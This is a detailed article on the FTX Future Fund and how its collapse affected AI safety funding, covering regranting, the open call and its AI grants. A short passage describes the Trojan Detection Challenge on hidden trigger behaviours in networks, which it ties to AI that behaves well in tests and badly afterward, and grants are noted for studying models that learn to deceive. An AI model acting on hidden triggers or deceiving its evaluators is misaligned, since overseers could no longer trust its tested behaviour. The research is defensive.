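# The Collapse of the FTX Future Fund and Its Consequences for AI Safety

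## How AI safety was funded before 2022 and who Sam Bankman-Fried was

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including research on the risks of AI. It operated from February to November 2022. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an American billionaire who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November with billions of dollars in customer deposits missing, and a New York jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff resigned, many of its promised grants never arrived, and people who had already received money faced demands to return it.

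### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord urged people to give a fixed share of their income, usually a tenth, to the charities that achieve the most per dollar. The early favorites provided cheap health measures in poor countries, such as bednets against malaria.

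People in the movement soon applied the same reasoning to careers. One piece of advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job and donating much of the pay. The argument was roughly that a graduate who joins a charity adds little, because she mostly displaces another applicant who would have done the work nearly as well. If she goes to a bank instead, she can pay for several charity workers whom nobody would otherwise have hired, and the banker she displaces would probably have given away much less. This works only if the job does little harm and charities are short of money rather than good people. By 2021 many in the movement doubted the second condition, at least for the causes discussed here.

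Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders hold that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be vastly more of them if humanity survives. On this view, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a great deal. Critics mostly doubt that anyone can tell which actions today will help people so far in the future.

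AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical work, such as alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend), and work on laws, standards and the conduct of AI companies. Longtermists considered the field one of their highest priorities because they thought advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Many AI safety researchers were not longtermists, but before 2022 most of the philanthropic money for their work came from donors who were.

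### Who paid for AI safety up to 2021

Little money went to AI safety before 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, estimated total spending in 2017 at about $9 million. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed that spending was between $10 million and $50 million a year. Such estimates depend heavily on what one counts, since AI companies also did safety research and rarely published what it cost.

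The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *Is effective altruism growing?* (Todd, 2021), published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy gave around $30 million a year across all causes in 2014 and 2015 and $200–300 million by 2017. It then held its giving at that level for several years to evaluate its progress and build up staff. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022) reported more than $400 million in recommended grants for 2021.

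Only a minority of that went to AI. In the same year, Open Philanthropy announced $300 million for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. If all of that counts toward the total, more than $100 million was left for everything else, including AI, pandemics, farm animals and scientific research. The main AI grantees were the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the alignment laboratory Redwood Research and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (NunoSempere, 2022) charts Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing catastrophic risks and shows more going to AI than to biosecurity in most years. Annual figures fluctuate because Open Philanthropy sometimes records a three- or five-year grant entirely in its first year.

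The next funder was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* puts his grants for that year at $22 million, again counting every cause he supports. He had pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at its lowest price of the year. That price was $718.11, which made his minimum $14.4 million. A large part of the field's income therefore already rose and fell with cryptocurrency prices before FTX's founders gave on any scale.

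Tallinn gave mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. Independent assessors study applications and recommend grants, and donors pay for them. The grants listed for the fund's two rounds in 2020 add up to about $5.4 million, and those for 2021 to about $19 million, more than $18 million of it from Tallinn. The 2021 lists include $1 million for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge and $591,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but also $979,000 outside AI safety, for an organization that plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

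The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a smaller scale and closer to individual researchers. Its *May 2021* grant report says it spent $1.4 million in 2020 and a further $1.65 million between November 2020 and the following spring. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues listed another $982,469 for 18 grantees in *July 2021*, and $2.08 million for 34 in the second half of the year in *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*. One grant in the December report gave a doctoral student at Columbia $90,000 to finish a thesis on getting AI agents to report accurately on their own actions. Another gave a recent physics graduate $4,800 for three months' work on how suddenly AI might advance.

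These sources of money overlapped. Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 in the first half of 2021 and $1.4 million in the second. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, expected it to rely mainly on larger funders from then on. Researchers could apply to several places for funding in 2021, but most of the money came from two fortunes.

### Bankman-Fried's path to FTX

The third fortune, Bankman-Fried's, grew very fast. He was born in 1992 to two Stanford law professors and studied physics at MIT. In 2012, MacAskill met him for lunch while in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to give a talk, and made the case for earning to give. Bankman-Fried took the advice, and after graduating in 2014 he joined Jane Street, a New York trading firm where he had interned, and gave away a large share of his pay.

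He left in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that autumn founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm in Berkeley. In its best-known early trade, Alameda bought bitcoin in the United States and sold it in Japan, where the price was higher. The hard part was persuading banks to move the proceeds back quickly enough to repeat the trade. Many of the first employees came from effective altruism, and a good number of them left after a dispute in 2018.

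In 2019 Bankman-Fried started FTX with Gary Wang, a programmer he had known since high school. The company was based in Hong Kong until 2021, when it moved to the Bahamas. Kahn (2022) noted in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* how often Bankman-Fried told journalists that he had gone into finance and cryptocurrency only to give money away.

Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $9 billion in April 2021. In July, private investors valued FTX at $18 billion, which raised Forbes's estimate to $16.2 billion. Later estimates went above $22 billion, and NunoSempere cites one of $24 billion for mid-2022. His wealth was mostly shares in a private company and digital tokens, with hardly any cash. 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2021 that the price would probably crash if the founders tried to sell a large part of their stakes.

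### Customer deposits, the FTT token and Alameda

A cryptocurrency exchange like FTX holds its customers' assets for them. When a customer deposits dollars or coins, they go into bank accounts or digital wallets that the exchange controls, and the exchange credits her with a balance in its own records. When she trades with another customer, the exchange usually changes only those records. It transfers the coins themselves when she withdraws them.

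This arrangement is safe so long as the exchange keeps what it holds for customers. A bank lends out most of its deposits, and its customers know it; in return regulators supervise it and, in many countries, a public scheme insures the deposits. FTX's terms of service told customers that their digital assets remained their own property and that FTX would not lend them out. An exchange that keeps to such terms can pay every customer on the same day. It earns its living from fees on trades. (Customers could choose to lend their coins to other traders, but that was a separate service.)

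FTT was a token that FTX created in 2019. Holders got discounts on trading fees, and FTX promised to spend a third of its fee income on buying FTT back and destroying it. The token was therefore something like a share in a company that keeps buying back its stock, except that holders had no vote and no claim on FTX's assets. Its price depended on how much business people expected FTX to do. If people lost confidence in FTX, the price would fall, so FTT was poor security for any loan that FTX might need repaid quickly.

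Alameda held a great deal of FTT. Bankman-Fried owned about 90 percent of the company and Wang owned the rest. Alameda was one of the main traders on FTX, where it stood ready to buy and sell so that other customers could always find someone to trade with. It was also secretly using FTX customers' money, although Bankman-Fried presented the two companies as separate.

### Why talent seemed scarcer than money

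None of this was public in 2021, and the new fortune changed how people in effective altruism thought about the movement's limits. Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46.1 billion to its causes: $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna, $16.5 billion from the FTX team and the rest from other donors. By his estimate, the total had grown 37 percent a year since 2015. The number of active members had grown perhaps 14 percent in the latest year, to 7,400.

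He called the gap a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with what he admitted were semi-made-up numbers. In his example, the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and donors wanted to employ 30 percent of those people at $100,000 a year each, which would cost $75 million a year. Spending 2 percent of the $10 billion each year, a rate the fund could sustain indefinitely, would provide $200 million, leaving $125 million with nobody to spend it on. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the wage bill would rise to $225 million, the income to $1 billion and the surplus to $775 million.

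On this view, another donor would add little compared with someone who could run a large project or judge grants well. Todd thought the overhang was clearest for longtermist causes and for building the movement, and less obvious for global health. Other evidence also suggested an overhang. In 80,000 Hours' October 2021 talk *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd noted that internet searches for the movement were flat, so fewer newcomers were coming than one might hope. Tallinn said that if ether held its price, he would have more to give than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure alone could handle. According to Karnofsky and Berger, Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its grants in 2022 and triple them by 2025, and to hire more than 30 people in 2022.

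A weakness of this calculation is that it measures donors' wealth, while researchers depend on what donors give. Todd put actual giving at about $420 million a year, around 1 percent of that wealth. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median answer was that it should be 3 percent. Good applicants could still find that a funder was short of cash. In the second half of 2021, Bergal and colleagues had to ask larger institutions for money to be sure of making every grant they thought good enough.

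Todd's 2021 illustration also valued FTX at its market price. He warned that the company's value could easily fall by 80 percent, and he advised individual donors to hold investments that did not rise and fall with Facebook and FTX. Without the FTX team's $16.5 billion, the illustration still shows a surplus of about $445 million. The loss of FTX would therefore not by itself have refuted the argument, provided the other large donors were willing to pay out more.

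### The FTX Foundation

When Todd wrote in July 2021, the FTX founders were giving only millions of dollars a year and had no foundation. By February 2022 they had one, and that month it launched the Future Fund as its arm for longtermist grants and investments. The launch announcement (FTX Future Fund, 2022) named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's main donor and listed major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Wang, and Nishad Singh. Ellison, who had also worked at Jane Street, was a chief executive of Alameda. Wang was FTX's chief technology officer, and Singh led its engineering. All four donors had made their money at FTX and Alameda, so having several donors did not protect the foundation against the failure of those companies.

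Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. He worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, who ten years earlier had persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away. According to Kahn, Bankman-Fried also set up a family foundation with his brother Gabe, called Building a Stronger Future, which promised $5 million to the news organization ProPublica.

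Outsiders had trouble establishing the FTX Foundation's legal status. In comments under the launch announcement, university staff asked for its full name, address and charitable status, and one asked about its status in the Bahamas. Beckstead's team supplied an address in Berkeley. Staff at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that they had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity in the United States, which state law and university policy required them to do before accepting its limit on overhead costs.

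The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. AI was one of several areas of interest, but $100 million was more than four times what Tallinn had given to all causes in 2021, and $1 billion was more than double Open Philanthropy's total for that year if that total was close to $400 million.

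## How the Future Fund made grants, February to October 2022

The Future Fund passed its $100 million minimum within about four months. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with roughly $25 million more likely to follow soon. The team was small for such a sum, as only Avital Balwit had joined the original four by the end of June.

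The fund had no program officers, the specialists who run a foundation's giving in one field. In its first year, the team wanted to learn which ways of giving would still work with far more money and little staff time. The launch announcement, *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), called this making "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". If a test failed badly, they hoped to be fairly confident that they should try something entirely different. The team started with two tests, an open call for applications and regranting, and also considered large prizes and recruiting founders for projects it wanted to exist.

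A commenter asked what the Future Fund would add to Open Philanthropy, which already funded much of the same work and seemed to have money to spare. Beckstead replied that the two funders had very similar worldviews, but that he hoped the Future Fund's new methods would lead to projects that would not otherwise have happened.

### Regranting

In regranting, a fund gives chosen outsiders, called regrantors, a budget for recommending grants, and approves their choices after a light check. The idea is that people who work in a field hear about promising projects before the fund's staff do.

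The fund began testing regranting with about 20 people in late February and expanded the program to more than 100 in early April. Most regrantors' budgets were toward the lower end of a range from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people became "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could recommend grants through a simplified form, and the fund gave their recommendations some deference. The team assigned people to the two roles partly at random. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial, or very roughly $1 million per regrantor.

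*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) described the regrantor's job as very independent. A regrantor found a person or project, handled all the correspondence and was responsible for the quality of the idea. The regrantor then recommended the grant to the fund, whose staff looked mainly for reasons to refuse it and usually replied within 72 hours. If they approved it, the fund paid the grantee. The fund was less willing to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already supported, because it wanted to find new things.

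The fund also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself, which gave them a reason to care how projects turned out, not just to spend quickly. Regrantors who did well could get a larger budget, and unspent money went back to the fund after six months.

The fund's speed helped Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, choose full-time biosecurity work over a job offer from a law firm. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him. Leach needed to decide soon, and the fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours.

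By mid-June, about two and a half months into the full program, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, less than a third of the money available. More than half of the regrantors had made none, while a few had spent their entire budgets and received more money.

### The open call and the staff's own grants

The open call lasted three weeks, from 28 February to 21 March. The team published a long list of project ideas, set no upper limit on how much applicants could request, and kept the form short. It asked applicants how much money a year their project could use productively at its largest. Founders of new organizations also had to send a one-minute video.

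The fund received more than 1,700 applications and supported 69 of them, or 4 percent, for a total of $26–27 million. Two people reviewed every application, and for most of the successful ones the team consulted at least two further experts. The first reviewer gave each application a score out of ten. About 20 percent, or 340 applications, scored six or more. The fund supported 18 percent of those, or about 61, which made up nearly nine in ten of its grants from this process.

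The team aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. About 12 percent took longer, usually because they were complicated, expensive, late or in an unfamiliar field.

The remaining 25 grants and investments, worth about $73 million, went to projects that the staff came across themselves and thought were good. Five of the largest add up to $46 million:

- $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants and advises wealthy donors, for it to give to others
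- about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism
- a $10 million investment in HelixNano, for trials of a Covid-19 vaccine
- $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship program for high school students
- $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong

### Where the money went

| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants of $500,000 or more | Money in those grants |
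|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 11 | $23 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | about $385,000 | 14 | $15 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 16 | $71 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 41 | $109 million |

The three channels total $130 million or $131 million because the fund gave two figures for the open call. The difference looks like rounding.

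The 41 largest grants made up 16 percent of all grants and 83 percent of the money. Another 119 grants, each below $50,000, totaled about $2 million. The average size of a regrant is especially misleading, because 110 of the 168 regrants were below $50,000. Without the 11 largest regrants, the average falls to between $50,000 and $60,000.

Staff gave out about 55 percent of the money in the conventional way, by picking projects they liked. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that these grants tested no new model, and compared them to work Beckstead had done for years at Open Philanthropy. Most of the individual grants came from the fund's experiments, such as regranting. Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and supplied a little over half of the roughly $20 million granted.

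### What the fund thought it had learned

By the end of June the team was most excited about regranting. Most of the regrants were for opportunities it would not otherwise have known about, and they seemed about as good as its other grants. Staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call, even counting the one-off work of designing the program. The team thought it would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor.

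That last figure was meant to reassure readers that regrantors were not wasting money. It also suggests that regrantors were useful mostly for finding projects. If the fund would have approved four-fifths of the spending anyway once it knew of the projects, deferring to the regrantors' judgment affected only the remaining fifth.

The open call did worse than the team had hoped. It took about twice as much time as planned, much of it spent arguing over borderline cases. Most of the interesting applications came from people already in effective altruism or working on the same problems, whereas the team had imagined that technology founders who had read Ord's *The Precipice* would propose new projects. The team had asked for projects that could start small and grow very large, but some applicants requested tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset. Biosecurity was the best area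 for unfamiliar projects, such as better protective equipment. The team still considered the return on its time and money reasonable, but had no plans for another call in the next few months.

It is unclear how far to trust these lessons, because the open call may have shown only that short calls reach insiders. One commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for somebody with a full-time job and no contacts in the movement to hear of the fund, think of a project and write it up. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the deadline.

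Dominik Peters asked whether the comparison of staff time counted the hours that regrantors put in. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be hard either way, since an open call also takes up applicants' time. Regranting appears to take less staff time partly because it moves the work to people outside the office, whom the fund then has to pay.

More fundamentally, the team was judging grants that were at most four months old, and it said it was too early to tell whether the new projects would succeed. Parker Whitfill, another commenter, suggested that the fund compare applicants just above and just below the line for funding, or use the random element in its choice of regrantors, and then assess everyone's results a few years later. The fund planned a more systematic review once the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX went bankrupt about six weeks after the trial was due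 to finish.

The other small experiments were mostly disappointing. The team closed its public forms for suggesting grants and prizes, which had produced less useful information than it hoped. It did test a prize, through a contest advertised on the blog Astral Codex Ten that offered up to $500,000 for changing the fund's opinion about AI risk.

### How the fund checked its grants

By May 2022 enough people were worried about careless spending that Beckstead answered them in public. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022), he rejected the idea that the fund's procedure amounted to "YOLO #sendit", and listed the steps that a typical grant went through:

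1. A staff member or regrantor recommended it.
2. A staff member looked for warning signs. Where necessary, colleagues then discussed legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other funders, harm to the effective altruism community and other possible damage.
3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
4. A second staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone gave final approval after an independent review.

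For regrants, the staff focused on possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They also checked that each grant fitted the foundation's charitable purpose and tax status. They could suggest improvements, but the regrantor could ignore them. According to the June update, this process stopped a small number of grants that looked harmful or inappropriate, and it may have stopped some good ones because the staff chose caution when unsure.

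The team rarely made formal estimates of costs and benefits. Beckstead said it made rough calculations mainly when its members disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area. For most applications, he kept a few standard numbers in mind, such as the size of each risk to humanity, and asked how concrete the plan was and how fast the grantee could sensibly grow.

All five steps were about the recipient and the project. None dealt with where the fund's own money came from.

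### Objections at the time

The broadest complaint was that money had become too easy to get. George Rosenfeld's *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) argued that the spending looked wasteful and self-serving to outsiders and made the movement more dependent on the judgment of a few grantmakers. *The vultures are circling* (2022) described people who boasted online that they only had to feign interest in the cause to get a grant. *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics* (2022) argued that such people were a greater danger than bad publicity.

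Beckstead replied with the list of checks, and added that the FTX Foundation was not the main funder of the movement-building that people were complaining about. The open call's 4 percent acceptance rate also suggests that the fund was selective. But the checks were better suited to catching dangerous projects than insincere people. For regrants, the fund relied on regrantors to know whether applicants were serious, which often meant knowing them personally.

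When a donor asked whether regrantors could fund people they knew, Aschenbrenner said yes, because a wide network was part of what made a regrantor effective. This made favoritism hard to avoid. Regrantors had to disclose conflicts of interest, and the fund might refuse a grant because of them. The rule seems sensible, but it relied on regrantors to report their own conflicts, and outsiders could not check for conflicts because the fund did not publish the list of regrantors.

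Some people defended keeping regrantors' names secret. Jeff Kaufman guessed that regrantors would be overwhelmed with requests if their names were public. Ryan Carey thought that applicants would learn to game the system, and that a harmful project would need to convince only one regrantor. A commenter called Gavin worried that every new acquaintance would seem to be after money. He accepted that secrecy could encourage nepotism and weaken accountability, but thought those risks were smaller. He also noted that private regrantors had until then existed alongside an open call, and asked how the fund would find newcomers without one. A researcher who knew no regrantors now had no obvious way to seek funding, a drawback that the arguments for secrecy did not resolve.

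Rejected applicants also got no reasons. Beckstead said that explaining some 1,600 rejections would take too much of the team's time, and that badly worded feedback could lead to public rows or threats of lawsuits. Ferenc Huszár doubted that a fund too busy to give any reasons could judge so many applications well. John Maxwell described a quicker method from the recruiting company Triplebyte, where interviewers ticked boxes and each box added a prepared paragraph to the candidate's email. He said the fear of lawsuits had proved greatly exaggerated there. Beckstead was open to something similar for people who had come close to getting a grant, and said the team would reconsider the question before its next open call.

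The university administrators who could not confirm the FTX Foundation's legal status had the more basic problem that the money could come from several sources. Beckstead explained in March that these included a nonprofit called FTX Foundation Inc. and a board member's donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends gifts. Investments in companies might come from somewhere else. When the fund put $1 million into the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, for example, Alameda received the shares.

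This flexibility helped the fund pay many kinds of recipient, but university administrators still needed documents for their files. In May an official at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked in a comment for proof that the foundation legally existed, and other readers voted the comment down. Ramakrishnan answered the Irvine campus by private message in June. Without proof of the foundation's tax-exempt status, Irvine could apply only at its full overhead rate, but the fund refused to pay universities more than 10 percent on top of direct costs. If the fund had a tax letter that covered these grants, it could have avoided these problems by posting the letter on its website.

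Hardly anyone in these discussions asked about the donor. Peter Wildeford did, in a comment on Beckstead's May post. He wrote that he liked FTX but wondered whether the fund should carry its name, since a scandal at the company could harm effective altruism. Bankman-Fried and Beckstead replied to other comments on the post but not to this one.

### Regranting after FTX

Manifund, an online platform for charitable funding, adopted the model in 2023, after the Future Fund had collapsed. It announced a program of about $2 million over six months and credited the Future Fund with pioneering the approach. Manifund itself grew out of a charity that Manifold Markets had set up to receive a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund. In its first year Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects, nearly all of it as grants.

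Manifund reversed the Future Fund's policy of secrecy by publishing the regrantor's name, the recipient, the sum and the regrantor's reasons. Readers can therefore see conflicts of interest that the Future Fund kept private. For example, the public note on Lauren Mangla's $50,000 regrant to Lightcone Infrastructure mentioned that Mangla's organization was working with Lightcone on new projects. Manifund has kept finding people willing to be regrantors on these terms, which weakens the argument that regrantors need anonymity. However, its regrantors control much less money than the Future Fund's did, so they probably attract less flattery.

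By mid-June 2022, the Future Fund's regrantors had given away six times as much as Manifund's had by mid-2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors up to mid-2026, for a total of $5.1 million and an average of about $15,000.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* bases its case for regranting on a few early successes. The main one is Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund treats the first grant like a stake in a startup, calculates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, and notes that this is more than the whole regranting program has cost.

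The calculation shows that regrantors noticed Timaeus early. It is a much weaker measure of how much good the money did, because a large second grant reflects what another funder expects from the work and is little evidence of results so far. It also leaves out the chance that someone else would have funded Timaeus a little later. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* makes the more modest claim that the money sped up the research by months. Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it turned out, and was raising money when it published the larger figure.

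The same grant shows why favoritism is hard to separate from local knowledge. One of the four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's Jesse Hoogland in a training program for AI safety researchers. Manifund calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other donors did not. A critic could argue from the same facts that the system rewards people with the right mentors. Manifund also reports that many of its 2025 regrantors had earlier received grants through the platform, so the people giving and receiving money come from much the same circle.

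Other funders now use similar arrangements, though not all call it regranting. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), about 40 people at Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund each have a budget of $400,000–500,000 for fast grants between its main rounds. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. Lightcone Commons, a joint grant process that started in July 2026, lets invited "direct grantors" pay a project immediately and be repaid from whatever the project receives in the next round. None of these programs is close to the $100 million the Future Fund set aside for six months. Coefficient Giving, which plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, still relies mainly on full-time staff.

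Manifund argues that a foundation can expand more easily by using part-time regrantors than by hiring quickly, which leaves it short of managers and trust. For 2026 it wanted at least $2 million and ideally $5 million. It also planned to ask regrantors who work at AI companies, some of whom have recently become rich, to fund part of their own budgets. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says they would benefit from seeing proposals they might otherwise miss and from the company of other regrantors. To the extent that they pay for their own grants, they are donors, and Manifund provides the introductions and paperwork.

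## What the Future Fund paid for in AI safety

The Future Fund made more grants for AI than for any other subject, but some other areas received more money. By the end of June 2022 it had made 76 AI grants worth about $20 million, which was 29 percent of its grants and 15 percent of the money it granted. It had given $34 million to projects to build up effective altruism and $30 million to work on biological risks and recovery from disasters.

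The fund's staff ranked AI among their highest priorities, so 15 percent is less than one might expect. This was partly because AI safety work was cheap. The AI grants averaged about $260,000, compared with about $600,000 for everything else, and most of them paid for salaries, student stipends or prizes. The biosecurity total included investments in vaccine companies, and a single grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism made up about 40 percent of the effective altruism total.

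### Who chose the AI grants

Regrantors were much keener on AI than the fund's own staff, according to the figures that Beckstead and colleagues published in June:

| Channel | AI grants | Money for AI | AI's share of the channel's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 of 168 | $11 million of $31 million | 35% |
| Open call | 15 of 69 | $5 million of $27 million | 19% |
| Staff-led | 1 of 25 | $5 million of $73 million | 7% |
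| All | 76 of 262 | $20 million of $132 million | 15% |

(The three channels add up to $21 million because of rounding.)

One $5 million grant to the research nonprofit Ought accounts for almost half of the regrantors' AI money. Without it, AI's share of their spending falls to about 23 percent, still more than three times the staff's share. The difference probably reflects the projects that each group came across. A regrantor who worked in AI safety would know students and independent researchers who needed a few months' pay. The staff mostly made large grants to established organizations, and those working on AI safety could already seek funding from Open Philanthropy.

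### From $20 million to $530 million

After FTX failed, the New York Times reported a far larger figure. *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022) said that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million on addressing the dangers of AI. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of the article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, this sum covered money given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of it was an investment in Anthropic, which builds AI models as well as studying their safety, and only about $30 million came from the Future Fund.

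That is still $10 million more than the June figure, because the fund kept making grants over the summer. Fortune (2022) put the fund's total for all causes at $160 million on 1 September, up $28 million since June. The fund's grants database, which survives in web archives, supports an AI total of about $32 million from February to August. If all these counts define AI the same way, AI received $10–12 million of the $28 million added over the summer, and its share of all the fund's grants rose to nearly 20 percent.

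The fund did not publish every grant. Its public lists had 112 entries by late July. About 34 of them, worth roughly $14 million, were mainly about AI, though the exact number depends on whether one counts projects that combined AI with immigration policy or biosecurity. At least $6 million of the AI money in the June figures therefore went to recipients not on those lists. The one staff-led AI grant probably accounts for most of this gap, since the only listed AI grant as large as $5 million, to Ought, came through a regrantor.

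A count of AI grants also leaves out money that reached the field indirectly. Lightcone's $2 million, for example, helped fund an office for effective altruist organizations and LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish.

### The main grants

Ought received its $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The safety argument for Elicit was that it could help people learn to supervise AI. Developers usually train models by rewarding good final answers, which becomes risky once people can no longer tell whether an answer is good. Ought wanted systems that reach an answer through small steps, each of which a person can check, and a tool for reading scientific papers was a practical place to develop this method. Skeptics could reply that Ought was mostly building a useful product, and that companies in a hurry would still train on final answers if that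 worked better.

FTX's lawyers later counted $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, between May and September 2022, although the center was not on the fund's July list. The center ran the ML Safety Scholars Program, for which a regrantor recommended up to $490,000. Up to 100 students would spend nine weeks of the summer studying machine learning and then technical topics in AI safety.

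The center's researchers also helped organize the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the fund gave $50,000 for prizes. A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone trained into a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then it does something else. Contestants had to identify which networks contained trojans without knowing the triggers. A successful method could in principle help find an AI system that behaves well in tests and badly afterward, though in that case nobody would have planted the behavior deliberately.

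The fund paid a further $30,000 for three prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference, for papers on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model). It wanted the winning papers to be more relevant to long-term threats than most research on the subject. Critics in the neighboring field of AI ethics disliked this kind of priority. As Kahn wrote in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022), they wanted money and talent to go to harms that existing systems were already causing. Kahn thought they had a point, but he saw no good reason for the two fields to be opponents, since both try to make AI systems do what people want.

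Several of the larger grants went to universities. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory there with his students and collaborators. Beckstead and his colleagues considered Levine's application a notable success for the open call. At the University of California, Berkeley, Anca Dragan received $800,000 to develop algorithms that learn what people value, and Sergey Levine received $600,000 to study how language models might learn to deceive or persuade. Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge received $380,000 to train versions of GPT-3 to point out flaws in other models' arguments. Recchia would then test whether the criticism helped non-experts judge those arguments.

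The Future Fund gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. One of ARC's main research problems was how to get an AI system to report what it knows when a person cannot check the answer. The fund also gave $100,000 for a student competition on the same problem.

AI Impacts, a small research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that had asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Another $250,000 went to a contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called "inverse scaling". Such tasks matter for safety because developers usually expect larger models to be better at everything and might not look for new faults.

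Most of the individual grants were much smaller. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months' salary and computing. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research or study, mainly in AI safety.

### The AI Worldview Prize

The fund opened its prize contest about AI risk on 23 September 2022 to test a funding method and to attract criticism. Beckstead wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgments that other people had not examined enough. The fund wanted to find any mistakes in those judgments before it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

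Entrants had three months to publish an analysis. The fund offered $500,000 for one that moved any of the following probabilities to a threshold:

| Statement | Current probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
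| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems able to do any job that a person can do for $25 an hour or less, or systems that change the world as much as that would. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, defined as the odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against each statement. Prizes started at $15,000 and went up to $1.5 million for larger changes. People who agreed with Beckstead could compete for a separate $200,000 prize for the best standard reference on the subject.

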